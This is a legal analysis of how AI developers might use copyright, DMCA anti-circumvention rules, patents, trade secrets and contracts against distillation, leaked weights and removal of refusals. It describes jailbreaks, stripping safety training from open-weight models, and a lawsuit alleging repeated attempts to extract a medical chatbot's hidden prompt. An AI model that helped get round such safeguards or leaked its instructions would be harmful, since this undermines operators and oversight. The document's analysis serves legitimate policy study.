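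Comparing each release to the last can make every step look small while the total grows quickly. Kimi K3, published in July, scored 33.3% on the same test, and scores rose to more than 80% in about three months. If every developer may match whatever is already public, nobody is responsible for that rise.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in overall ability. For hacking, AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. K3.1 Pro fits that range, since its weights came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. AISI treats the delay as a warning period, and wrote in July that defenders had "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Once that period ends, attackers can use an open-weight model for attacks that previously required getting past Anthropic's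 monitoring. AISI put the computing cost at about $42 for each successful attack by K3.1 Pro.

Defenders can download the same model. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how fast defenders make these repairs, which none of these tests measured. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

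How much danger the hobbyist in case 2 adds depends heavily on the model and the subject. Removing refusals from K3.1 Pro would give hackers almost nothing new, because the original already attempted every attack AISI requested. Removing them from a model that has detailed information about dangerous biology and reliably refuses to discuss it could add a great deal of danger, unless a model with equally detailed information and no refusals is already online.

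## Copyright, patents and the ban on breaking digital locks

Copyright is an obvious remedy to try because it arises automatically when someone creates a work and binds people who never signed anything, such as the strangers running the mirrors in case 3. To win, a developer has to show that copyright protects the thing at issue, that the developer owns the copyright, and that the defendant copied protected material. The outcome depends on whether the copier took source code, answers or weights.

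### Source code

Source code is the text programmers write to tell a computer what to do. American copyright law treats it much like a book, and a company normally owns the code its employees write. An AI developer has code for training a model and separate code for running the finished weights. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) consider the code for running the weights the part of an AI system most likely to qualify for copyright protection.

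Copiers seldom need the developer's code. Many interchangeable programs can run published weights, and someone holding leaked weights can usually switch to one of these or write a replacement. A laboratory that only asks a model questions never sees the code. Developers may also hold copyright in less of their code than they suppose, because American law requires a human author, which excludes programs written entirely by a model.

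### Answers

The US Copyright Office reaffirmed the human-authorship rule in a January 2025 report. The Office concluded that writing a prompt generally does not make someone the author of the result, according to Hulse, Newby and colleagues in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. They add that the Office rejected calls to change the law to counter international competition, including from foreign companies that distil American models.

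The Office had explained its reasoning in 2023 with an example. When a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the user chooses the subject and the style, but the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compared the user to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The model's developer is even further from the finished text, since its staff did not know that anyone would ask for the poem.

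The best-known court case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by his "Creativity Machine". He listed the machine as sole author and himself only as owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

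The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case without ruling on its merits, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up human authorship in another case. Thaler's case was also unusually easy because he disclaimed any human contribution. A developer would argue that its staff shaped the model's tone and habits through thousands of training examples, and so helped to write every answer. Under the Copyright Office's reasoning, this argument would probably fail, because the staff never decided what any particular answer would contain.

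Developers have mostly assigned their rights in the answers to users anyway. OpenAI's terms give the user all of the company's rights in an answer, "if any". Anthropic's terms do the same, but only for users who comply with them, so a copier who broke the terms would receive no rights. Anthropic would keep any rights it had in those answers, but it probably has none.

### Weights

Copyright in weights is a closer question. Someone who downloads a leaked model copies the file exactly. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an American appeals court held that copyright covers object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no human can read it. Weights also depend on human choices about training data and methods, so a developer might compare itself to a photographer, who counts as the author of a photograph even though the camera records the image.

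Henderson and Lemley think copyright does not protect model weights in most cases. Object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote the weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and an automated process then sets billions of numbers. Weights also differ from photographs, because a photographer sees roughly what the picture will show, while no engineer has any particular weight in mind.

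Even if a court accepted the engineers as authors, it could still reject a copyright claim to a model's weights because the weights are functional. American copyright does not cover processes or methods of operation, and the weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns a question into an answer.

A developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation, meaning a creative selection or arrangement of existing material. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not earn copyright and refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory. Gathering everything available on the web takes a lot of work but involves very little selection. The developer would also have to argue that its weights contain the training texts. Authors suing AI companies are trying to prove that, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would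 make the argument.

### British, Chinese and European law

British law can protect a work that has no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years. A developer could plausibly claim copyright in its model's weights under this section, since it arranged the training.

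The British rule could treat either the developer or the user who wrote the prompt as the author of a chatbot's answer. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court treated the designer of a pool video game, not the player, as the author of the images on the screen. But a chatbot's user contributes more to an answer than a player does to the images in a pool game. British courts also expect an original work to be its author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to show for a work without a human author. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation that raised the possibility of abolishing the rule.

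Chinese case law has been more willing than the US Copyright Office to recognise copyright in AI output, but it gives that copyright to the user. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that someone who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion owned the copyright, because the choice and revision of prompts reflected that person's own judgement. In distillation, the same reasoning could give the copier the copyright in the original model's outputs, because the copier wrote the prompts.

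The European Union has a separate database right that does not require an author. It lets someone who has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. This right seems to suit AI developers, whose main complaint is about lost investment. The United States has no equivalent.

But the right fits models badly. The law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. A stored collection of answers fits the definition better, but a developer creates its model's answers, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that only money spent collecting or checking existing data counts, not money spent creating it. The right also belongs only to makers based in the EU,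 so an American company would need to show that a European subsidiary had made the database.

### Meta's LLaMA notices

Meta's response to a leak shows what a developer can achieve by claiming a copyright that no court has confirmed. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked them. On 20 March, a company acting for Meta wrote to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a project that helped people download the model. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) identified LLaMA as Meta's property by linking to a blog post, but did not explain which part of the model was protected by copyright or who its author was.

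GitHub removed the project and all the copies other users had made, 403 repositories in total. It did not have to decide whether Meta's claim was valid. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that a hosting company escapes liability for its users' infringements if it follows the notice-and-takedown rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 statute. Hosts lose very little by complying with a notice, but they risk a lawsuit if they ignore it.

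An uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. The host may then restore the material unless the complainant sues. For Meta, suing would have meant defending its copyright in the weights. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up sending notices as the model spread and people began to contest them.

In October 2024 the Copyright Office wrote that the question of copyright in generative AI models "has not been conclusively determined", and no later ruling appears to have settled it. The developer in case 3 can use takedown notices to get the weights removed quickly from large American hosts, even if its copyright in them is doubtful. The notices are much less effective against a host outside the reach of American law, or an uploader who is willing to contest them.

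### Why distillation escapes

A ruling that copyright protects weights would help the developer in case 3 but not those in cases 1 and 4. Copyright forbids copying, and a company that trains on a teacher model's answers never has the teacher's weights to copy. Hulse and colleagues note that the student may have an entirely different architecture. A court could then hardly find the two sets of weights similar enough for infringement.

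In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), companies copied a rival's program while working out how it functioned, then wrote their own compatible products. Appeals courts held that this intermediate copying was fair use, the American copyright exception for certain unlicensed uses. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to this kind of reverse engineering. Someone who only questions a model copies none of its program, which makes the defence easier than it was for Accolade or Connectix.

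This defence is weakest on the stored answers. A company that saves 50,000 answers about tax forms has copied them all word for word. If American law gave the developer copyright in the answers, the developer could sue for infringement over those copies alone, and the company would have to argue fair use. The rule on human authorship therefore matters more for distillation than anything a court might decide about weights.

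### Refusals and filters as digital locks

The DMCA also bans breaking digital locks. Section 1201 forbids anyone to "circumvent" a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and forbids supplying tools made for that purpose. This is why breaking the encryption on a film disc can be illegal even for someone who bought the disc. A model's refusals and filters are also technical measures that people get around, so the section looks like a ban on removing safeguards.

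The Copyright Office considered the question in 2024. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from section 1201 on the Office's advice. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in AI models, and academic and industry groups asked for it to cover "trustworthiness" research generally. They feared that a researcher who used a jailbreak to test a chatbot might be breaking the law.

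In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption because the researchers probably did not need it. Under the statute, a measure such as a password controls access if users must ordinarily supply some information, or apply some process, with the owner's authority to get in. Perlmutter concluded that common safeguards such as filters, hidden instructions that the operator adds to a user's prompt, and safety training do not control access, because anyone can already use the model and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer.

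Perlmutter also doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything, because the model processes a cleverly worded prompt in the same way as any other. Fine-tuning was the closest thing to case 2 in the proceeding, and she thought a claim based on it would face several difficulties. One was that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, which suggests that refusals barely function as a lock.

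The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, agreed with most of this but argued that a researcher who used a jailbreak to extract an operator's hidden instructions would be circumventing a protection, since operators often train models not to reveal them. Perlmutter disagreed, but NTIA's example is stronger than most. A refusal to explain how to make a poison doesn't protect a copyrighted work, but a person may have written the hidden instructions, so they could be one, and the model's refusal keeps them from the user.

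The Librarian adopted the recommendation in full. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Office's view does not bind courts. Perlmutter also described some of the evidence as thin and limited her analysis to closed models that people use online.

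The argument against applying section 1201 is even stronger for open-weight models. The hobbyist in case 2 lawfully downloaded the entire model before removing anything, so the refusals cannot be controlling access to it. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), an appeals court reasoned that a printer maker's authentication system did not control access to a program in the printer because printer owners could already read the program.

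The ban probably doesn't cover the laboratory in case 1 either. Most of the trial courts that have considered the point hold that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even if the user obtained it by deception or had no permission to use it. The laboratory's passwords are valid, even though it opened its thousands of accounts under false names. Hacking the login system itself would be different, as would breaking the encryption on a file of weights, provided that copyright protects something in the file. In case 3, the ban might therefore apply to the original thief, but the mirrors hold copies from which the lock has already been removed.

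Even if a court rejected these arguments and treated refusals as locks, section 1201 would be a poor safety law, because it forbids only what the copyright owner has not authorised. A developer could publish a model under a licence allowing anyone to remove its refusals, and removing them would then not break the section. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a hobbyist who gives the altered model away would not face them. Safety researchers who remove refusals to study them would need an exemption. The next set of exemptions begins in October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. A new statute modelled on section 1201 could drop the link to copyright.

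### Patents

Patents protect inventions, so protection does not depend on whether a model's answers have a human author or whether the copier saw the weights. Hulse and colleagues, patent and technology lawyers, suggest that a developer could patent the process of running a new and inventive teacher model, collecting its answers, and training a student on them. Anyone who carried out those steps without permission would infringe. They cite a study in which about four in five infringement verdicts between competitors led to a permanent injunction, a court order to stop infringing.

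Getting such a patent may be difficult. Distillation has been public since 2015, so the novelty would have to lie in the teacher model. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court that hears American patent cases rejected patents that only applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data. The developer would also have to publish a description detailed enough for other experts to reproduce the invention, which could make the model easier to copy.

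A patent would be hardest to enforce against the laboratory in case 1. It trains its model privately, and Hulse and colleagues accept that the developer may be unable to detect the infringement unless watermarks in the answers carry over into the student model. The laboratory also trains abroad, where an American patent does not apply. American law restricts imports of products made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the same appeals court limited this rule to physical goods. A patent is more promising against the customer in case 4, if the customer trains and sells its product in the United States.

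### Developers' own use of other people's work

AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote, generally without asking. Many critics think these companies should not own what the models produce. Henderson and Lemley observe that companies that scraped others' content "want to prevent the same thing from happening to them". Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* relays a similar complaint from Business Insider that Meta used copyright to protect its Llama models while arguing against copyright protection for everyone else.

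Developers who object to competitors training on their models' output face a legal argument as well as an accusation of hypocrisy. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a judge ruled that Meta's training on the books of thirteen authors was fair use on the evidence before him. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) reports that he found the use "highly transformative". If Meta may train on copyrighted novels, it is hard to see why a competitor may not train on a chatbot's answers, which copyright probably does not protect. American copyright law also denies protection to any part of a work that uses existing material unlawfully, so a developer that lost a case over its training data could lose some of its claim to copyright in the weights.

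Developers can reply that fair use depends on what the copier does with the material. A chatbot trained on Claude's answers may be a direct substitute for Claude, whereas a model trained on novels is not usually a substitute for any one of them. A Delaware trial court considered this kind of difference in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025) and held that Ross had no fair use defence for copying a legal publisher's notes to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed. But people had written those notes, and if a developer has no copyright in its model's answers, the question of fair use does not arise.

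Anthropic's better reply is about deception and has little to do with copyright. A company can consistently believe that anyone may learn from text they obtained honestly, and that opening 24,000 accounts under false names is dishonest. Anthropic's complaint about the Chinese laboratories rests partly on that deception, but its own record makes this harder to argue. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Similar disputes continue. In a complaint filed in May, the publisher Cognella (2026) accused Meta of exploiting its copyrighted works to build Llama.

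## Trade secrets and unfair competition

A trade secret must be secret but does not need an author, so a developer whose copyright claim fails can still have a trade secret claim. American officials and journalists already describe distillation in these terms. Egypt Independent's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026), a CNN story about the September advisory, begins by saying that the agencies alleged theft of trade secrets. CNN quotes the advisory itself as referring more vaguely to "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which suggests that not all such attacks are IP theft.

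### What a developer has to prove

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets the owner of a trade secret sue in US federal court, but the owner must first show that the information qualifies as a trade secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, almost any business or technical information can qualify if competitors do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The information must also have economic value because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. For example, a drink company's recipe can be a trade secret, but the drink's taste cannot, because anyone who buys a bottle knows it.

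The owner must also show that the defendant misappropriated the secret, meaning wrongly acquired, disclosed or used it. Acquiring a secret is wrongful if done by "improper means", which the U.S. Code (2021) defines to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaching a duty to maintain secrecy. The definition excludes reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made. For example, a chemist may buy a drink, analyse it and sell an identical one, but may not bribe a factory worker for the recipe.

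The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, defines a secret in nearly the same way but treats reverse engineering a little differently. Article 3 (reproduced by EU Monitor) permits the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is available to the public, or that the person studying it lawfully possesses while "free from any legally valid duty" to limit what they learn. A contract can therefore remove the right to reverse-engineer, although the wording leaves some doubt whether it can do so for publicly available products. American law has no such condition in its text. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, considers it an open question whether breaking an AI company's terms of service turns reverse engineering into improper means.

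### Leaked weights

Tishler, a trade secret litigator, thinks the weights of a leading closed model easily qualify as trade secrets. They are very expensive to produce, they are valuable largely because competitors lack them, and developers guard them. An employee who takes the file without permission, or a hacker who copies it, is clearly liable.

The people running the mirrors in case 3 can be liable even though they took nothing from the developer, if they knew or had reason to know that the weights came from someone who obtained them by improper means. After a widely reported leak, few of them could claim ignorance, so their better defence is that the weights are no longer secret.

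A California appeals court accepted a similar argument in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, had spread across the internet in late 1999, and hundreds of websites had it by the time the industry sued Andrew Bunner for posting it. The court held that the industry was not entitled to a preliminary injunction against him, because the information had probably stopped being secret before the case began. It added that an obscure or short-lived posting would not necessarily destroy a secret.

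A developer whose weights leak therefore has to act within days, while there are few mirrors. It may have slightly longer than the film industry had with DeCSS, a DVD-decryption program short enough to print on a T-shirt, because a frontier model is slow to download and hard to run. Once the file has spread widely, the developer can still claim damages from the original taker, but its case against the host of each new mirror weakens.

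In case 2 there is no claim at all over the weights, because the developer published them.

### Whether a model's answers contain a secret

When a model is cloned by extraction, it is hard to identify a secret that was taken, because the copier has only the model's answers, which the developer sells to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj thinks a claim is therefore very unlikely to succeed under current law. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, reaches the same view for Britain and the EU, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat outputs as secret when thousands of users can see them.

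A developer could reply that the secret is what millions of answers reveal together. Tishler quotes an analysis that defines it as "the aggregate of learned representations", meaning everything the model learned during its expensive training, which the owner offered only through controlled access. On this view, extraction differs from buying a product and taking it apart, because the developer never released those representations. But the copier does not obtain them either, since the student model ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour, much as the chemist's drink tastes like the original.

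The best precedent for the developer is a dispute between Compulife, which had a database of life insurance rates, and its competitors. Some of the rates were not public, but visitors to Compulife's website could look up individual quotes for free. The competitors used a program to collect, or scrape, quotes from the site automatically. In the 2020 appeal, which Tishler recounts, the court said they took more than 43 million quotes in four days. It held that the compilation could be a trade secret even if no single quote was. The court reasoned that Compulife had allowed the public to look up as many quotes as a person could, but that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could".

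After a second trial, the same appeals court upheld judgment for Compulife. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, Judge Brasher (2024) likened the scraping to a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to learn a secret process. Nobody knew what share of the database the competitors had taken, but they had taken enough to threaten Compulife's business, and its sales had fallen. The court left in place an injunction, $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

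Scraping Compulife's quotes is much like distilling a model's answers, but the two differ in important ways. First, Compulife's database existed before anyone scraped it, and each quote revealed a piece of it. A model composes an answer when someone asks, so there is no stored collection to take, and the copier's own questions determine much of what the resulting collection contains. Second, Compulife's competitors used a robot to do more than a human visitor could, whereas an API exists so that customers' programs can send requests in bulk. The comparison is closer for someone who automates an ordinary chat subscription, which Anthropic's consumer terms forbid.

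Brasher also narrowed the 2020 ruling somewhat. He noted that scraping "may be perfectly legitimate" and stressed that the competitors had copied the order of Compulife's copyrighted code to make theirs work. Sokhansanj points out that nobody alleges anything similar about distillation.

### Whether false accounts make extraction improper

The laboratory in case 1 lied to get its accounts, and the statute lists misrepresentation among improper means. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American state laws, says that reverse engineering is lawful only if the person obtained the product fairly and honestly, for example by buying it on the open market. The firms that Anthropic accused could not have bought access to Claude honestly in China, where it is not on sale. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, from the newsletter legallayer, adds that the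 right to reverse-engineer protects people who own a product outright, while an API customer has only a conditional licence.

Courts have also been unsympathetic to people who get past precautions by lying. One of Compulife's competitors obtained its software by pretending in an email to work with a licensed customer. The defendants argued that Compulife should have verified the claim. Judge Brasher replied that precautions only have to be reasonable, and that Compulife was entitled to believe someone who asked for help on a real customer's behalf.

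The opposing argument is that misrepresentation matters only if it is used to acquire a secret. If an honest customer would have received the same answers, the lie gave the laboratory access to the service but revealed nothing confidential. Breach of contract does not solve this problem, because the only breach the statute lists is of a duty "to maintain secrecy". AI companies' terms forbid customers to build competing models but generally do not require them to keep the answers secret, and customers publish those answers every day. Guan, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, writes in *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation* that reverse engineering through a public interface is presumptively lawful in the United States, though the line between that and improper means "remains blurred".

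False accounts probably defeat the reverse engineering defence in case 1. But the developer would first have to prove that the laboratory had acquired a secret, and ordinary answers probably aren't one. Its chances would be much better if the laboratory had obtained something the developer deliberately withholds, such as genuine reasoning traces.

The customer in case 4 is in a stronger position than the laboratory because it used its own name and didn't lie to anyone. In Europe, its contract might remove the protection for reverse engineering, but the developer would still have to identify a trade secret.

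### Hidden instructions: OpenEvidence v. Pathway

An operator's hidden instructions are a better candidate for trade secret protection than its model's answers. OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI model answers doctors' questions, sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical over such instructions in February 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get past a restriction on non-medical users. Pathway then allegedly tried dozens of times to trick the model into revealing its instructions. In its complaint, OpenEvidence quoted a Pathway co-founder, Louis Mullie, as wanting a copy of the "full prompt with exemplars".

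OpenEvidence could therefore point to both a deception and information that it had tried to hide. Pathway (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that OpenEvidence had neither identified a trade secret nor described any misappropriation. The second argument could have been a serious problem for OpenEvidence, because a failed attempt to obtain a secret is not misappropriation under the civil statute.

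OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway in October 2025, before the judge ruled, after Pathway was bought by Doximity, a medical technology company that OpenEvidence was suing separately. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue Pathway again and said it would pursue its allegations in the Doximity case, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) highlights one question this left open, which is what information counts as "readily ascertainable" by proper means. A competitor may argue that a model's instructions meet that description if a few cleverly worded sentences can get the model to recite them.

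### No developer has tested the theory

By early December 2026, no AI developer appeared to have brought a trade secret suit over distillation. Trade secret suits between AI companies are mostly about staff who change jobs. In June, a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI, finding that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Apple sued OpenAI the following month.

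The companies may have reasons not to sue over distillation. A developer that sued would have to hand over documents about its own training methods. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, testified in another lawsuit this year that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and that using other companies' AI to validate one's own was standard practice. The developer could also lose, and a ruling that a model's answers are not secret would help later copiers.

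A defendant could also admit collecting the answers but say that it used them only to check its own model. Tishler notes that checking a model and training one can both involve large numbers of structured questions, so the developer would have to prove how the defendant used the answers.

### Conduct abroad and criminal charges

The DTSA reaches further abroad than most American laws. It covers conduct outside the United States if the offender is an American person or company, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) shows that the second condition can require very little. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who brought thousands of confidential documents with them. Hytera then built competing radios and sold them worldwide.

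The engineers took the documents in Malaysia, but Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A federal appeals court held that this promotion was a use of the secrets in the United States and allowed Motorola to recover profits from sales in other countries too. It upheld about $407 million under the DTSA, including punitive damages. The court held that copyright law applies much more narrowly abroad and ordered the trial judge to recalculate the copyright damages.

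The laboratory in case 1 would probably meet this condition if it sold its model to American customers, or perhaps if its questions went to servers in the United States. Collecting the money could be harder than it was from Hytera, which had American subsidiaries and customers to lose.

Prosecutors can charge individuals, who may face arrest when they travel. Theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage, in which the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, carries up to fifteen. Axios mentions the 2024 indictment of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had copied internal files about Google's AI computing systems, which is much closer to case 3 than to distillation.

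Criminal law also covers attempts and conspiracies, so a prosecutor only has to show that the defendant tried or agreed to steal what they believed was a trade secret. That could matter for failed attempts to extract reasoning traces or hidden instructions, which the civil statute does not cover. But the prosecutor must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt and, for economic espionage, must also show the link to a foreign government. The September advisory's claim that the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns would fall well short of proving that link.

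### The Beijing court and the cartoon filter

A Chinese court has protected a model without requiring authorship or secrecy. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has a filter that turns users' photos and videos into animated characters. The company trained the filter's model on artists' hand-drawn characters paired with real-life images. A rival, Yiruike, later added an animated-girl filter to its app B612, and Douyin sued.

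In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for Douyin against Yiruike, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. The court found the architecture of the two companies' models and the data in their layers highly identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The judges declined to protect Douyin's model by copyright and relied instead on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause that requires businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. They held that Douyin had an interest worth protecting because it had invested heavily in its model and gained income and a market advantage from it, and that Yiruike had violated the ethics of the AI field by using the model's structure and parameters directly.

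The decision fits case 3 well because a mirror of leaked weights is an exact copy, though the developer would have to show that whoever ran the mirror was competing unfairly. It fits distillation less well because the judges relied on the similarity between the two models' parameters, and a student's parameters would not resemble its teacher's. A developer would have to persuade a Chinese court that using a competitor's answers is as unethical as using its weights.

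Chinese cases about scraped data may be more useful to Anthropic. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) lists the filter dispute among eight typical unfair competition cases, along with one in which a court protected a platform's collected data from a competitor that took its traffic. Since October 2025, Article 13 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has also forbidden businesses to use fraud, coercion or evasion of technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like fraud. It is less clear that a developer "holds" answers its model has not yet written. Anthropic would also have to explain how it lost business in a country where it refuses to sell.

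German law has a similar rule against selling an imitation of a competitor's product if the seller dishonestly obtained the knowledge needed to make it. The United States once had a broad equivalent. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a competitor's fresh reports, even though nobody owned the facts in them. Federal copyright law has since displaced most state claims of this kind, and courts apply the rest narrowly.

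None of these claims depends on whether the copier removed any safeguards. The court ruled against Yiruike even though its filter was harmless. The hobbyist in case 2 can remove the safeguards from a published model without misusing anyone's trade secret. An injunction against a leaked or distilled model may keep a dangerous product off the market, but the developer decides whether to ask for one.

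## Terms of service, model licences and computer-access law

A contract can protect information that has no author and is not secret, because it depends only on the parties' promises to each other. The major developers of closed models require customers to promise not to train competing models on their models' answers. Breach of that promise gives a developer its most direct claim against the customer in case 4, but the promise binds only those who made it. Computer-access law applies to everyone, even without an agreement, but it covers only how a person gained access to someone else's computer.

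### What customers promise

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual users from using answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid collecting answers automatically and bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers also bans training competing models, with some exceptions. An older version (2023) forbade "model extraction or stealing attacks" by name.

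Anthropic's ban depends on the customer's purpose. In its terms for schools, Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", and gives training a competing AI model as one example. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded the same clause in Anthropic's main commercial terms. That version also forbids customers to help anyone else do this, which would cover the resellers who supplied accounts to Chinese laboratories.

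Henderson and Lemley recorded in February 2025 that Google's terms for the Gemini API banned users from building models that compete with Google's developer services and from trying to extract Gemini's weights. Microsoft's clause for Copilot was broader and banned using its answers to train any other AI service, whether or not that service competed with Microsoft's.

All these bans apply equally to a student model with excellent safeguards and to one with none.

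### Open-weight licences

Whether the hobbyist in case 2 breaks a licence depends on which model they downloaded. The MIT licence and Apache 2.0 are general software licences that many AI developers have adopted. Both let anyone change the files and publish the result, mainly on condition that they keep the legal notices, and neither has terms about safeguards. Meta and Google wrote their own terms. Meta's policy for recent Llama models forbids intentionally removing safety measures, which is what the hobbyist does. Google's terms for Gemma 3 forbid attempts to override or circumvent safety filters.

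| Licence | Example | Removing refusals | Training another model on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek R1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-120b | Allowed | Allowed |
| OpenRAIL-M | Early Stable Diffusion | Allowed, but listed harmful uses are not | Allowed, but the same uses stay forbidden |
| Meta's Llama licence | Llama 4 | Forbidden | Allowed if the new model's name starts with "Llama" |
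| Google's Gemma terms | Gemma 3 | Forbidden | Allowed, but Google's restrictions apply to the new model |

Google tried to apply its restrictions on Gemma to every copy of the model. Its terms require anyone who passes on an altered version to impose the same restrictions on the recipient, and a model distilled from Gemma's answers counts as an altered version.

Some model licences require users to credit the developer but not to keep the model's safeguards. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence, adding only that a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or earns more than $20 million a month, must display the model's name. The hobbyist could remove all of K2's refusals without breaking that licence.

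California's AI Transparency Act makes one safety term compulsory in some AI licences. Large developers of systems that generate images, video or audio must put a hidden mark in the output identifying it as AI-made, and anyone who licenses such a system from them must be required by the licence to keep the marking. A developer that knows a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes this duty to stop, so it applies whether or not a court would enforce the licence. However, the Act protects only the marking, not a model's refusals.

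### The claim against the paying customer

To enforce its terms against the customer in case 4, the developer has to show that the customer agreed to them, broke them, and caused a loss by doing so.

Showing that a user agreed to the terms is the easy part of enforcing them. American courts generally enforce terms that a user has to click to accept, but not terms that are only available through a link somewhere on a website. They decide case by case when a sign-in page has a notice beside the button saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms. A company that accepted a business agreement and then paid the invoices every month has little basis for denying that it agreed.

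A customer that sells a small model for answering tax questions could also argue that it did not breach the terms, because its model does not compete with a general chatbot. OpenAI would reply that people often ask ChatGPT about their taxes. Microsoft's wording would avoid this argument because it does not mention competition. Under any wording, the developer would still have to prove that the customer trained on the answers.

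Loss is harder to prove. The customer paid for every answer, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that a company can show much damage from the use of answers it doesn't claim to own. Even if the developer found clients who had left it for the customer's tax product, it would have to show that they would have stayed had the customer trained on something else, such as an open-weight model's answers.

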